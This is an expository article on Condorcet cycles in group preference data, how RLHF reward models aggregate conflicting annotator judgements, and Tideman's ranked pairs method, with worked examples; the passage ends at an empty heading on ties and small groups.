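# Condorcet cycles in group preference data, the ranked pairs method, and group preferences as a reward signal

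## Pairwise majorities, cycles and reward models

In a Condorcet cycle, a majority of a group prefers option A to option B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, even though each member ranks the three options consistently. The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and political philosopher. Cycles are a topic in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how many people's differing preferences combine into one collective decision. Some voting rules include a procedure for handling cycles. Nicolaus Tideman published one such rule, ranked pairs, in 1987. It gives larger majorities precedence over smaller ones.

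The subject has recently gained a second application in language models, which companies train on people's judgements of the models' answers. People disagree about answers much as they disagree about candidates, so any training method that uses these judgements combines conflicting preferences in some way, whether or not anyone chose it for that purpose.

### Rankings, majorities and margins

Suppose that Ines, Omar and Ruth read three answers that a language model gave to a question about how their town should spend a budget surplus. Answer A recommends repairing the roads, answer B a tax cut, answer C a swimming pool. In the vocabulary of social choice the answers are options, just as the candidates in an election would be. Each of the three readers puts the options in order, with no ties:

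| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | A | B | C |
| Omar | B | A | C |
| Ruth | A | C | B |

Such an order is called a ranking. Three options allow six rankings, and each of these three people holds a different one. A group's profile is the full list of its members' rankings, such as the table above.

To find out what the group thinks of two options, one ignores the third and counts heads. Ines and Ruth put A above B, and Omar puts B above A, so more than half the group prefers A to B. That verdict is a pairwise majority. Its margin is the number of people who prefer the winner minus the number who prefer the loser, here 2 − 1 = 1. The other two pairs work the same way:

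| Pair | For the first option | For the second option | Pairwise majority | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Ines, Ruth | Omar | A | 1 |
| B against C | Ines, Omar | Ruth | B | 1 |
| A against C | Ines, Omar, Ruth | nobody | A | 3 |

If *k* out of *n* people prefer the winner and the rest prefer the loser, the margin is *k* − (*n* − *k*), or 2*k* − *n*. When everyone gives a strict ranking, the margins are therefore all odd if *n* is odd and all even if *n* is even. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) uses this fact. A tie, which is a margin of 0, is possible only in an even-numbered group. Three people, for example, always produce margins of 1 or 3.

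A majority graph shows all the verdicts at once. It has one point for each option and an arrow, or edge, from the winner of each pair to the loser, with the margin written beside it. For Ines, Omar and Ruth there is an arrow from A to B with a 1, an arrow from B to C with a 1, and an arrow from A to C with a 3. (Terminology varies a little here. *The River Method* (2025), which concerns another voting rule, keeps the name "margin graph" for the version with numbers and uses "majority graph" for the bare arrows.)

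Both of A's arrows point outwards, so A beats every other option by pairwise majority. An option that does this is called a Condorcet winner. A group can't have two Condorcet winners, because each would have to beat the other.

The graph contains less information than the profile. It records that two of the three people prefer B to C, but not that those two are Ines and Omar. Many of the problems that can arise with majorities come from this missing information.

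### Transitivity

A preference is transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always means preferring A to C. Every ranking is transitive, because if A is higher in a list than B, and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C. The same is true if someone scores each option and prefers the one with the higher score, since if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A scores higher than C. Scoring options therefore ranks them, with ties where scores are equal, and adds some information about the distances between them.

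Majority preferences are not guaranteed to be transitive. They are transitive in the example, where the group prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, but the third preference did not follow from the first two. Ines and Ruth formed the majority for A over B, and Ines and Omar formed the majority for B over C. Only Ines was in both majorities, so only she had to put A above C to be consistent. Omar and Ruth also put A above C, but their other choices did not require it. Any two majorities in the same group must share at least one member, so this reasoning guarantees only one vote for A over C.

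McGarvey's 1953 theorem generalizes this point. Suppose a graph has an arrow between every pair of options, pointing either way, and each arrow is labelled with an odd number as the majority's margin. For any such graph, there is some group of people, each with a consistent ranking, whose majorities match it exactly. The arrows can run from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, which is a Condorcet cycle, so a group's majorities can be inconsistent even when every member's ranking is consistent.

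Among three options without ties, a cycle is the same as a failure of transitivity. Larger sets of options allow longer cycles, but Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if no pair ties, any set with a cycle also contains a cycle of three. Three options are therefore enough to study the problem in its basic form.

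Without ties, a group that has no cycle always has a Condorcet winner. A group that has a cycle may also have one, because the cycle can be among lower-ranked answers. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers in which one beats the others with 53, 52 and 51 per cent support, and those other three form a cycle. Someone who only wants the best answer can ignore that cycle, but it matters for scoring all four.

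### From comparisons to one number per answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent work on AI. The method suits requests that have no checkable right answer. For example, nobody can list everything that makes advice about a town budget good, but RLHF only needs readers to say which of two pieces of advice they like better, which most can do.

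*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard RLHF procedure in three stages. Developers first take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The model then produces several answers to each of many prompts, people compare the answers, and the developers use the comparisons to train a reward model. This second model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which is higher for answers that people preferred. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. OpenAI used this procedure to train InstructGPT, presented in 2022, and people preferred its answers to those of much larger models trained without it. Commercial developers now seldom run the stages just once. They keep collecting comparisons and retraining the reward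 model as part of a longer process of refinement.

In each comparison, a person sees a prompt and two answers and picks one. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert mentions an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models. Before training, however, almost all developers reduce each judgement to a chosen answer and a rejected one, which discards the strength. If people rank a longer list, developers often break the ranking into pairs. The rankings of Ines, Omar and Ruth would yield nine pairs, three from each person, with the same counts as the table of pairwise majorities above. Two of three choose A over B, two of three choose B over C, and all three choose A over C.

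To get from such counts to numbers, developers need an assumption about how rewards and choices are connected. Nearly always they use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* and *y′* are two answers to it, and ≻ means "preferred to". The left-hand side, *P*(*y* ≻ *y′* | *x*), is the probability that a person drawn at random from the group prefers *y* to *y′* given prompt *x*. On the right, *r*(*x*, *y*) and *r*(*x*, *y′*) are the rewards of *y* and *y′* as answers to *x*. The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number *t* into a probability between 0 and 1, and *e* is the constant 2.718….

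The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the predicted shares. Two answers with equal rewards each get 50 per cent of the choices. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 gets 73 per cent, rising to 88 per cent for a difference of 2 and 95 per cent for a difference of 3.

The model also ties the pairs to one another, and more tightly than transitivity alone would. Under the formula the odds in favour of *y* are *e* raised to the reward difference, and since differences add up, odds multiply. If the group favours A over B by 2 to 1 and B over C by 2 to 1, the model requires it to favour A over C by 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Ines, Omar and Ruth favour A over C by 3 to 0. No set of rewards reproduces all three counts exactly, so training has to find the best compromise. It does so by choosing the rewards that make the recorded comparisons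 as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\big)$$

where *y*⁺ is the chosen answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one. The penalty is small when the chosen answer already has the higher reward by a good distance (0.13 for a lead of 2) and large when it trails (2.13 for a deficit of 2). For the nine comparisons in the example, the minimum lies at rewards of about 1.15 for A, 0 for B and −1.15 for C, if one fixes B at zero. These rewards imply 76 per cent support for A over B, 76 for B over C and 91 for A over C, against actual shares of 67, 67 and 100. The percentages are somewhat off. The order is right, and all three pairwise majorities agree with it.

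An actual reward model is a neural network and does not store a separate number for each answer. It must also learn from a sparse sample of comparisons to score answers that nobody has compared, to prompts that nobody has tried. But it still outputs one number for each answer, as in the toy case.

### What training does with the number

In the last stage the developers adjust the language model to maximise

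$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here π denotes the probabilities that the model in training gives to each possible answer, and π_ref denotes the probabilities it gave before this stage. ρ is the collection of prompts and 𝔼 is an average, so the first term is the average reward of the model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and the positive number τ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well.

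In the ideal case, training multiplies the old probability of each answer by *e* raised to its reward divided by τ, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the old model gave answers A and B equally often, the reward gap of 1.15 makes the new model give A about three times as often as B when τ is 1, and about three hundred times as often when τ is 0.2. Developers typically keep τ small, according to Liu and colleagues, so a two-to-one vote among three readers can lead the model to give the same answer almost every time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the language model trained on it.

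The usual statistical reading of the reward is that answers have a true quality, everyone perceives it with some noise, and more comparisons average the noise away. This is reasonable where people mostly agree. But Omar may not have misjudged the road repairs; he may simply want lower taxes. Where the disagreement is real, Halpern and colleagues argue that fitting a reward model is also a way of settling a dispute, with the reward as the collective verdict.

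The economic theory behind the single number does not cover groups. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person whose preferences meet a few conditions, including transitivity, acts as if maximising one numerical utility. Lambert doubts that the people who label answers meet those conditions, since their preferences drift and depend on how the choice is framed. Even if every individual has a strict and stable ranking, as Liu and colleagues assume, the theorem gives Ines, Omar and Ruth a separate utility each, but no joint utility for the three of them.

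Liu and colleagues require only that whenever more than half the group prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher reward. This standard is weaker than the Bradley–Terry formula because it ignores the size of the majorities. The rewards 1.15, 0 and −1.15 meet it, which is possible because the majorities among Ines, Omar and Ruth put the answers in a single order, from A down to C. If the majorities formed a cycle, no set of rewards could meet the standard.

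## How consistent rankings produce a cyclic majority

Condorcet described such a cycle in 1785, in the preface to a long book about probability and majority decisions. He was criticising ordinary elections, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Someone who votes for A, he pointed out, gives no opinion about B and C. Barnett (2020), in *The French Connection*, translates two of his examples. Both have 60 voters, and in both A is the first choice of 23, B of 19 and C of 18. Only the lower places differ:

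| Ranking | Voters in the earlier example | Voters in the later example |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 23 |
| A, C, B | 23 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 19 | 17 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 16 | 8 |

These two electorates have the same first-choice counts, so A would win an ordinary election in either one with 23 votes. In the earlier example, C beats A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19, so C is the Condorcet winner despite having the fewest first choices. In the later one, A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25, so every candidate loses to another.

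Few people noticed the discovery. According to *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025), it was forgotten for nearly 150 years, until the economists Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow revived it around 1950.

A cycle needs only three people, and a small change to the town budget example produces one. Ines, Omar and Ruth all preferred the road repairs (A) to the swimming pool (C). Suppose that Omar and Ruth change their minds on this one point. A and C stood next to each other in both of their rankings, so each of them can swap the two and leave everything else alone:

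| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | A | B | C |
| Omar | B | C | A |
| Ruth | C | A | B |

A still beats B by 2 to 1 and B still beats C by 2 to 1, but now C beats A by 2 to 1. Each ranking in the table is the one above it with the top option moved to the bottom. Such rankings are called rotations of one another, and every cycle among three options requires them.

### One hundred annotators

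Annotators are the people who compare a model's answers for its developer. Suppose that 100 of them rank three answers to the same prompt, and that they care about different things. In order of accuracy the answers are A, B, C. In order of brevity they are B, C, A, and in order of friendliness C, A, B. Each annotator goes by one quality only:

| Annotators | What they go by | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
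| 40 | Accuracy | A, B, C |
| 35 | Brevity | B, C, A |
| 25 | Friendliness | C, A, B |

Counting heads for each pair gives a cycle:

| Pairwise majority | Votes | Margin | Who forms the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65–35 | 30 | The accuracy and friendliness groups |
| B over C | 75–25 | 50 | The accuracy and brevity groups |
| C over A | 60–40 | 20 | The brevity and friendliness groups |

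The group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although no annotator has these cyclic preferences. A different coalition forms each majority, and each annotator belongs to exactly two of the three. The 40 who care about accuracy, for example, are in the majority for A over B and B over C, but in the minority on C over A.

Whichever answer the developer picks, a majority of the annotators would prefer the same alternative. If it picks A, 60 of them would prefer C. If it picks B, 65 would prefer A, and if it picks C, 75 would prefer B. Holding the votes one after another doesn't help, because the order decides the result. If A meets B first and the winner meets C, C wins. If B meets C first, the final winner is A, and if C meets A first, it is B. Barbaro and Kurella mention that political scientists have worried about cycles partly because whoever controls the voting order can decide the winner.

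### How large the majorities can be

In a cycle of three, the weakest majority has at most two thirds of the votes. Rankings are transitive, so anyone who agrees with the majorities for A over B and for B over C disagrees with the one for C over A. The same holds for any other two of the majorities, so each person agrees with at most two of the three. This means *n* people supply at most 2*n* votes in total for the three winning sides. If every winning side had more than two thirds of the votes, the total would exceed 2*n*.

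The 100 annotators cast 65 + 75 + 60 = 200 votes for the majority side, which is the maximum, because each annotator agrees with exactly two majorities. Condorcet's 60 voters cast only 110 of a possible 120 such votes, because the ten who rank the candidates B, A, C or C, B, A agree with just one majority each.

The limit applies only to the weakest majority. If 49 people rank the options A, B, C, another 49 rank them B, C, A and two rank them C, A, B, then B beats C by 98 to 2, while A beats B and C beats A, each by 51 to 49. But a unanimous vote can't be part of a three-way cycle, because it would leave only *n* votes for the other two majorities, and each of those needs more than half of *n*.

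The argument extends to a cycle of *r* options. A transitive ranking must disagree with at least one of the *r* majorities, so each person agrees with at most *r* − 1, and the weakest majority has at most a share of

$$\frac{r-1}{r}.$$

The smallest majority in a cycle can be at most three quarters for four options, 80 per cent for five and 90 per cent for ten. Groups can reach these limits. If five equal groups each hold a different rotation of the ranking A, B, C, D, E, then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, D beats E and E beats A, each with 80 per cent of the vote.

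Acting only on large majorities can still produce a cycle if there are enough options. With three options, a threshold above two thirds prevents cycles, but with five, even a three-quarters threshold does not. The five groups' rankings also contain a smaller cycle, in which A beats C with 60 per cent, C beats D with 80 and D beats A with 60. As in any three-option cycle, the majorities are not all above two thirds. A three-quarters threshold would discard the two 60 per cent majorities but leave the larger cycle intact.

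Condorcet seems to have known the case of three candidates. In Barnett's translation, he observes that no contradiction arises if one accepts a proposition only when it has "a plurality of one third". If he meant a lead of one third of all the votes, the winning side has two thirds. The rankings of Ines, Omar and Ruth produce a cycle with leads of exactly one third, so the lead has to be greater than that. He also notes that there is no contradiction when more than half the voters rank the same candidate first, since that candidate beats both others.

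### Preferences that rule cycles out

Some kinds of disagreement never lead to a cycle, however large the group. Black identified the best-known kind, single-peaked preferences, in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if one can arrange all the options in a line, the same for everyone, so that each person has their own favourite place on it and likes options less as they get further from that place on either side. For example, suppose that three answers differ only in length, and each annotator likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length. Someone who likes the short answer best will then prefer the medium one to the long one, and someone who likes the long answer best will prefer the medium one to the short one.

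With three options, this means nobody ranks the middle one last, which prevents a cycle. Suppose a majority prefers the short answer to the medium one. None of these people ranks the medium answer last, so they all rank the long answer last. They therefore prefer the short answer to the long one, and the short answer beats both others. The same reasoning applies if the long answer beats the medium one. If neither beats the medium answer and there are no ties, the medium answer beats both. In every case there is a Condorcet winner, and three options with a Condorcet winner can't form a cycle.

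In 1966 the economist Amartya Sen found a weaker condition, called value restriction, that still prevents cycles. Among any three options, there must be one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks in the middle, or one that nobody ranks last. Single-peaked preferences satisfy this condition because nobody puts the middle option last. It also covers groups in which nobody ranks a certain option first or nobody ranks a certain option in the middle. For example, if everyone ranks the swimming pool either first or last, the town can't have a cycle over the three proposals, even if it is sharply divided over the pool.

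Elsholtz and List (2005), in *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions*, show why the condition works, using nothing harder than addition. They assume an odd number of voters, to avoid ties. Write *n*<sub>ABC</sub> for the number of people with the ranking A, B, C, and so on. If A beats B and B beats C, then

$$n_{ABC}+n_{ACB}+n_{CAB} > n_{BAC}+n_{BCA}+n_{CBA},$$

$$n_{ABC}+n_{BAC}+n_{BCA} > n_{ACB}+n_{CAB}+n_{CBA}.$$

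Adding the two lines and cancelling the common terms leaves *n*<sub>ABC</sub> > *n*<sub>CBA</sub>. If C also beats A, the other two combinations give *n*<sub>BCA</sub> > *n*<sub>ACB</sub> and *n*<sub>CAB</sub> > *n*<sub>BAC</sub>. Since none of these numbers can be negative, a cycle from A to B to C and back requires at least one person with each of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A cycle in the opposite direction requires the three reversed rankings. Within either set, every option appears once in first, middle and last place. If there is an option that nobody ranks in a particular position, each set is missing a ranking, so neither cycle can occur. With more than three options, checking every set of three is enough, since any longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

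The 100 annotators fail Sen's condition completely:

| | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| B | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| C | 25 | 35 | 40 |

A zero anywhere in this table would have ruled out the cycle. The table has no zeros, so the preferences also aren't single-peaked, however the answers are ordered along a line. Putting B in the middle comes closest to single-peaked, since only 25 annotators rank it last.

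A group can violate value restriction without having a cyclic majority. The condition depends only on which rankings occur, so one annotator with an unusual ranking can be enough to break it. Elsholtz and List also give an exact test that uses the number of people who hold each ranking. Two people with opposite rankings, such as A, B, C and C, B, A, cancel out in every pairwise comparison, so one can remove them both. After removing as many such pairs of people as possible, there is a cycle exactly when the people who remain hold all three rotations of one ranking and no rotation accounts for half of them or more. No two of the 100 annotators have opposite rankings, and the largest group has 40, which is less than half, so there is a cycle. In Condorcet's later example, the cancelling leaves 15 voters with A, B, C; 17 with B, C, A; and 8 with C, A, B. The largest group is 17 out of 40, so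 again there is a cycle.

### Any pattern of majorities can occur

Without a restriction on the rankings, nothing restricts the majorities, as McGarvey proved in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953). One can build a group with any desired pattern of majorities two people at a time. To make A beat D among four options without affecting any other pair, add these two:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
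|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | A | D | B | C |
| The other | C | B | A | D |

Both people rank A above D. They disagree about every other pair, because one ranks B and C below A and D, while the other ranks them above A and D and in reverse order. Together they add 2 to A's margin over D and nothing to any other margin. Adding two such people for each arrow in the desired graph produces the whole pattern. With *m* options there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so *m*(*m* − 1) people are enough, which is 12 for four options and 90 for ten. Later constructions need far fewer.

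Repeating a pair of people increases the margin. The profile of 100 annotators can in fact come straight out of this method, starting from nothing but its three margins:

| Desired majority | Pairs of people | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B by 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| B over C by 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| C over A by 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 40 | 35 | 25 |

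To produce odd margins, we start with one person, whose ranking makes every margin 1 in one direction or the other, and then add pairs of people until each margin is right. McGarvey's theorem concerns the direction of the arrows. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) credits Debord (1987) with the full version, which also covers the size of the margins when they are all odd or all even.

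### The chance of a cycle under random rankings

The oldest way to estimate how often cycles occur is to assume that each person picks one of the six rankings independently and with equal probability. Social choice theorists call this assumption impartial culture. Three people can then have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, all equally likely. A cycle requires all three rotations of a ranking, so each person must hold a different one. The six rankings form two sets of rotations, and each set can be distributed among three people in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles are cyclic, or 5.6 per cent.

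The chance of a cycle grows slowly with the size of the group. The values in Harrison-Trainor's paper imply 6.9 per cent for five people and 8.2 per cent for fifteen. As the group grows, the chance approaches a limit of about 8.8 per cent, which the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud first calculated in 1952.

One might have expected 25 per cent. Three pairs with two possible winners each allow eight majority graphs, and two of the eight are cycles. But the graphs aren't equally likely, because the people behind them have transitive rankings. Of the six rankings, only A, B, C agrees with both "A over B" and "B over C", and only C, B, A agrees with neither. The other four agree with one of the two. A random voter who helps one link of the cycle is therefore more likely than not to hurt the next. If one counts agreement as +1 and disagreement as −1, the correlation between any two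 links is −1/3. In a very large group the three margins around the circle follow a normal distribution with these correlations, and the chance that all three have the same sign, which is what a cycle means, is

$$2\left(\frac{1}{8}-\frac{3}{4\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{3}\right)\approx 0.088.$$

With no correlation the second term would vanish and leave the naive 25 per cent.

Liu and colleagues instead treat every mix of the six rankings as equally likely, so a group with 40 per cent of one ranking and none of another is as probable as a group with one sixth of each. In their simulation, about 6 per cent of the mixes give a cycle. Under impartial culture, by contrast, a large group nearly always has close to one sixth of each ranking, so every pair is close to a tie and small random differences decide all three majorities. Both figures are for three options, and the chance of a cycle somewhere rises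 quickly as options are added.

### Why real groups are not random

Impartial culture describes a population with no shared opinions. No option is better liked than any other, and whether someone prefers A to B is unrelated to their politics or taste. Liu and colleagues themselves call the assumption strong and often unrealistic. Barbaro and Kurella checked it against surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which respondents rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. For 1,422 of 1,429 parties and candidates, or 99.5 per cent, they could reject the hypothesis that respondents rated them at random. The surveys averaged about 1,730 respondents per election, enough for such a test to detect even a modest departure from randomness, so the 99.5 per cent figure doesn't measure how far from random the ratings were.

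Barbaro and Kurella found that respondents gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position on a left–right scale, and that this distance alone accounts for about half of the variation in ratings. Strict value restriction still rarely holds, because a large survey will include nearly every possible ranking. They argue that an approximate version is enough, in which people rank the option in the ideological middle last less often than the others. In the Netherlands in 2017, for instance, fewer than 20 per cent of respondents put the centrist party D66 last among the three parties that won most pairwise contests.

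A group that mostly agrees on what the middle option is can still have a cycle, but only if at least one of its majority votes is close. In the example above with groups of 49, 49 and 2, only two people in a hundred rank B last, and there is still a cycle. In a cycle from A to B to C and back, the only people who agree with both A over B and C over A are those with the ranking C, A, B, all of whom put B last. If *k* out of *n* people put B last, those two majorities have at most *n* + *k* votes in total, so the smaller one has a margin of at most *k*. For the 100 annotators, *k* is 25 and the smallest margin is 20.

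Whether annotators agree on a middle option depends on what they are judging. Even in elections, a single scale often cannot describe voters' ratings. Barbaro and Kurella found that 49 per cent of their elections required three underlying dimensions and another 34 per cent required two. Answers that differ in accuracy, brevity and friendliness have no obvious order from left to right, and preferences over them can be cyclic even when they are far from random. A developer who drew 101 annotators at random from a large population split 40, 35 and 25, like the profile above, would find the cycle about 98 per cent of the time, and more often with a larger sample.

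## How ranked pairs turns a cycle into a ranking

The majorities of the 100 annotators contradict one another, so any ranking of the three answers has to overrule at least one of them. Ranked pairs overrules small majorities in favour of larger ones. The procedure that Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, proposed comes down to four steps:

1. Find the winner and the margin for every pair of options.
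2. List these majorities from the largest margin to the smallest.
3. Go down the list and keep each majority, unless the ones already kept imply the opposite. In that case, discard it.
4. Read the ranking off the majorities that remain.

For the annotators, the list is B over C (50), A over B (30), C over A (20). The first two majorities put A above B and B above C, so A is above C. Step 3 discards the third majority because it contradicts this. The ranking is A, B, C, so A wins. A majority prefers C to A, but the majorities against B and C are larger.

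Tideman described the procedure as a process of elimination. It starts with all six possible rankings. B over C rules out the three with C above B, which leaves A, B, C; B, A, C; and B, C, A. A over B then rules out the last two. No remaining ranking has C above A, so that majority is ignored. Later authors usually describe the rule as locking in majorities, as *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) does. The two descriptions always agree, because some remaining ranking will have C above A unless the kept majorities imply A above C.

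### Tideman's example with 27 voters

Tideman's paper includes a harder case, with five candidates and several cycles:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 7 | v, w, x, y, z |
| 3 | z, y, v, w, x |
| 6 | y, z, w, x, v |
| 3 | w, x, v, z, y |
| 5 | z, x, v, w, y |
| 3 | y, x, v, w, z |

All 27 voters rank v, w and x next to one another, which makes these three candidates clones. Ten voters rank them v > w > x, nine rank them w > x > v, and eight rank them x > v > w. These are the three rotations of one ranking, and nearly equal numbers of voters hold each, so the clones form a cycle with large margins. Each clone is also in a much weaker cycle with y and z.

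| Majority | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| w over x | 11 | Keep |
| v over w | 9 | Keep |
| x over v | 7 | Discard, because v is above w and w is above x |
| y over z | 5 | Keep |
| v over y, w over y, x over y | 3 each | Keep all three |
| z over v, z over w, z over x | 1 each | Discard all three, because each clone is above y and y is above z |

The resulting ranking is v, w, x, y, z. The tied margins don't affect it, because the tied majorities don't conflict with one another and the procedure can take them in any order. The procedure discards a majority of 7 but keeps others of 5 and 3, so a majority's size alone doesn't determine whether it is kept.

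### Exactly when a majority is lost

Ranked pairs keeps the majority for X over Y unless a chain of kept majorities, all at least as large, already leads from Y to X. People often shorten this to "drop the weakest majority in each cycle". The short version gives the same result for a single cycle of three with a unique smallest margin, but it can discard too many majorities when cycles overlap.

Suppose that the model produces a fourth answer, D, which is a weaker version of B. All 100 annotators prefer B to D, 70 prefer A to D, and 55 prefer D to C:

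| Majority | Votes | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over D | 100–0 | 100 | Keep |
| B over C | 75–25 | 50 | Keep |
| A over D | 70–30 | 40 | Keep |
| A over B | 65–35 | 30 | Keep |
| C over A | 60–40 | 20 | Discard, because A is above B and B is above C |
| D over C | 55–45 | 10 | Keep |

There are now three cycles. Besides the old cycle of A, B and C, one runs from A to D to C and back to A, and another from A to B to D to C and back to A. D over C is the weakest majority in both new cycles. Ranked pairs keeps it anyway, because both cycles depend on C over A, which the method has already dropped. That leaves no chain from C to D to contradict D over C, so the ranking is A, B, D, C. Dropping the weakest majority from each of the three cycles would also remove D over C, leaving no basis for ranking C against D. With other margins, this difference in method can change which option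 ranks first.

The converse does hold. Whenever ranked pairs discards a majority, that majority closes a cycle in which no other majority is smaller.

### A complete ranking with the Condorcet winner on top

If no two margins are equal and none is zero, ranked pairs always produces exactly one ranking, and the ranking is complete. For any two options X and Y where X beats Y, the procedure either keeps this majority or discards it because a chain of kept majorities leads from Y to X. Either way, the kept majorities order the two options. They can't order them both ways, because that would form a cycle, which step 3 prevents. Every pair therefore has an order, and the orders are consistent with one another.

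If there is a Condorcet winner, ranked pairs puts it first. The method would discard one of the winner's majorities only if a chain of other majorities led back to the winner, and the last link of that chain would have to be a majority against the winner, which can't exist. By the same argument, if every option in a group beats every option outside it, the group takes the top places, and cycles further down can't affect them. In the example from Liu and colleagues, where one answer beats three others that form a cycle, ranked pairs puts the unbeaten answer first and then uses the margins to order the other three.

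### Why moving an option up cannot make it lose

Intuitively, a winning option should still win if one voter ranks it higher and changes nothing else. Tideman called this condition non-negative responsiveness, and most authors now call it monotonicity. Tideman noted that the alternative vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, violates it.

A test for comparing two rankings shows why ranked pairs satisfies this condition. The better ranking is the one that agrees with the largest majority on which the two differ. When no margins tie, the ranked pairs ranking is better than every other. Any other ranking matches it on all majorities larger than the one where they first differ, so both rankings agree with every majority the procedure kept before reaching that one. If the procedure had discarded that majority, the ones already kept would force both rankings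 to go against it, and they would not differ there. The procedure must therefore have kept it, so the ranked pairs ranking agrees with it.

Now suppose that A wins and that one voter then moves A up. A's winning margins can only grow, its losing margins can only shrink or turn into wins, and all other margins stay the same. The old ranking has A first, so wherever it disagrees with a ranking that has a different option first about a pair that includes A, the old ranking places A higher. Among all the pairs on which the two rankings disagree, the majorities that support the old ranking are therefore at least as large as before, and those that support the other ranking are no larger. The old ranking was better before the change, so it is still better afterward. Since the new ranked pairs ranking has to be better than every other ranking, it must also have A first.

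The rule gives extreme priority to larger majorities. Under the test, a ranking that respects one majority of 30 is better than one that violates it and respects ten majorities of 28. Tideman conceded that this might seem inappropriate, but argued that a rule based on margins seems to need this priority to treat clones properly.

### Clones

Tideman devised the rule to solve the problem of clones. His paper begins with an election for class treasurer at his school when he was 12. He was running against a girl named Michelle, and after a quick calculation he also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

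Suppose that all of Michelle's voters ranked Charlotte second, and all of Charlotte's voters ranked Michelle second. The two friends are then clones, because nobody ranks Tideman between them. Michelle would have beaten Tideman by 23 to 13 if Charlotte had not been on the ballot. The trick fails under ranked pairs because each friend still beats Tideman by 23 to 13, so he comes last however his own 13 voters rank the other two.

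Tideman called a rule independent of clones if removing one clone from the ballot never changes whether some member of its set wins or whether any particular candidate outside the set wins. Vote splitting violates this condition. The Borda rule, which ranks candidates by Borda score, violates it in another way, because a party gains by nominating a second candidate whom everyone ranks just below its first. Of the 13 rules Tideman examined, only two were independent of clones. One was the alternative vote, which can reject a Condorcet winner. The other declares a tie whenever there is a cycle at the top. Tideman wanted a rule that avoided all of these faults.

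Ranked pairs is independent of clones because each voter places all the clones on the same side of any outsider, which gives them identical margins against it. Suppose a ranking has outsiders between two clones, with c above them and d below. Take the one with the largest margin for or against the clones. If the clones beat this outsider, moving d up next to c gives a better ranking by the test above. If the outsider beats the clones, moving c down next to d does. The best ranking therefore never separates clones. The order within the block then depends only on the margins between clones, and the place of the block depends only on their shared margins against outsiders. Removing one clone changes neither the order of the others nor the place of the block. The argument works only if no margin is zero and no margins tie, except the ties that clones create.

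This is also why the sizes of majorities have to take precedence over their number. Adding a clone copies majorities without changing their sizes, so a rule that adds margins would count the same disagreement several times.

In the 27-voter example, v wins. If v withdraws, ranked pairs gives the ranking w, x, y, z, so another clone, w, wins. Tideman constructed the example to show how a simpler rule, minimax, fails. Minimax picks the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. Here that is y, with a worst defeat of 3. But without v, the worst defeat of w falls from 9 to 1, and w wins. The large margins among the clones had counted against all three of them, although those margins are irrelevant to whether a clone or y should win.

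Clones are easier to produce when the options are texts. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples near-duplicate drafts of a document and slightly altered copies of an AI model on a leaderboard. The guarantee covers only exact clones, so it no longer applies if even one annotator ranks a third answer between two near-duplicates, though the result may well stay the same.

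### Ties and small groups

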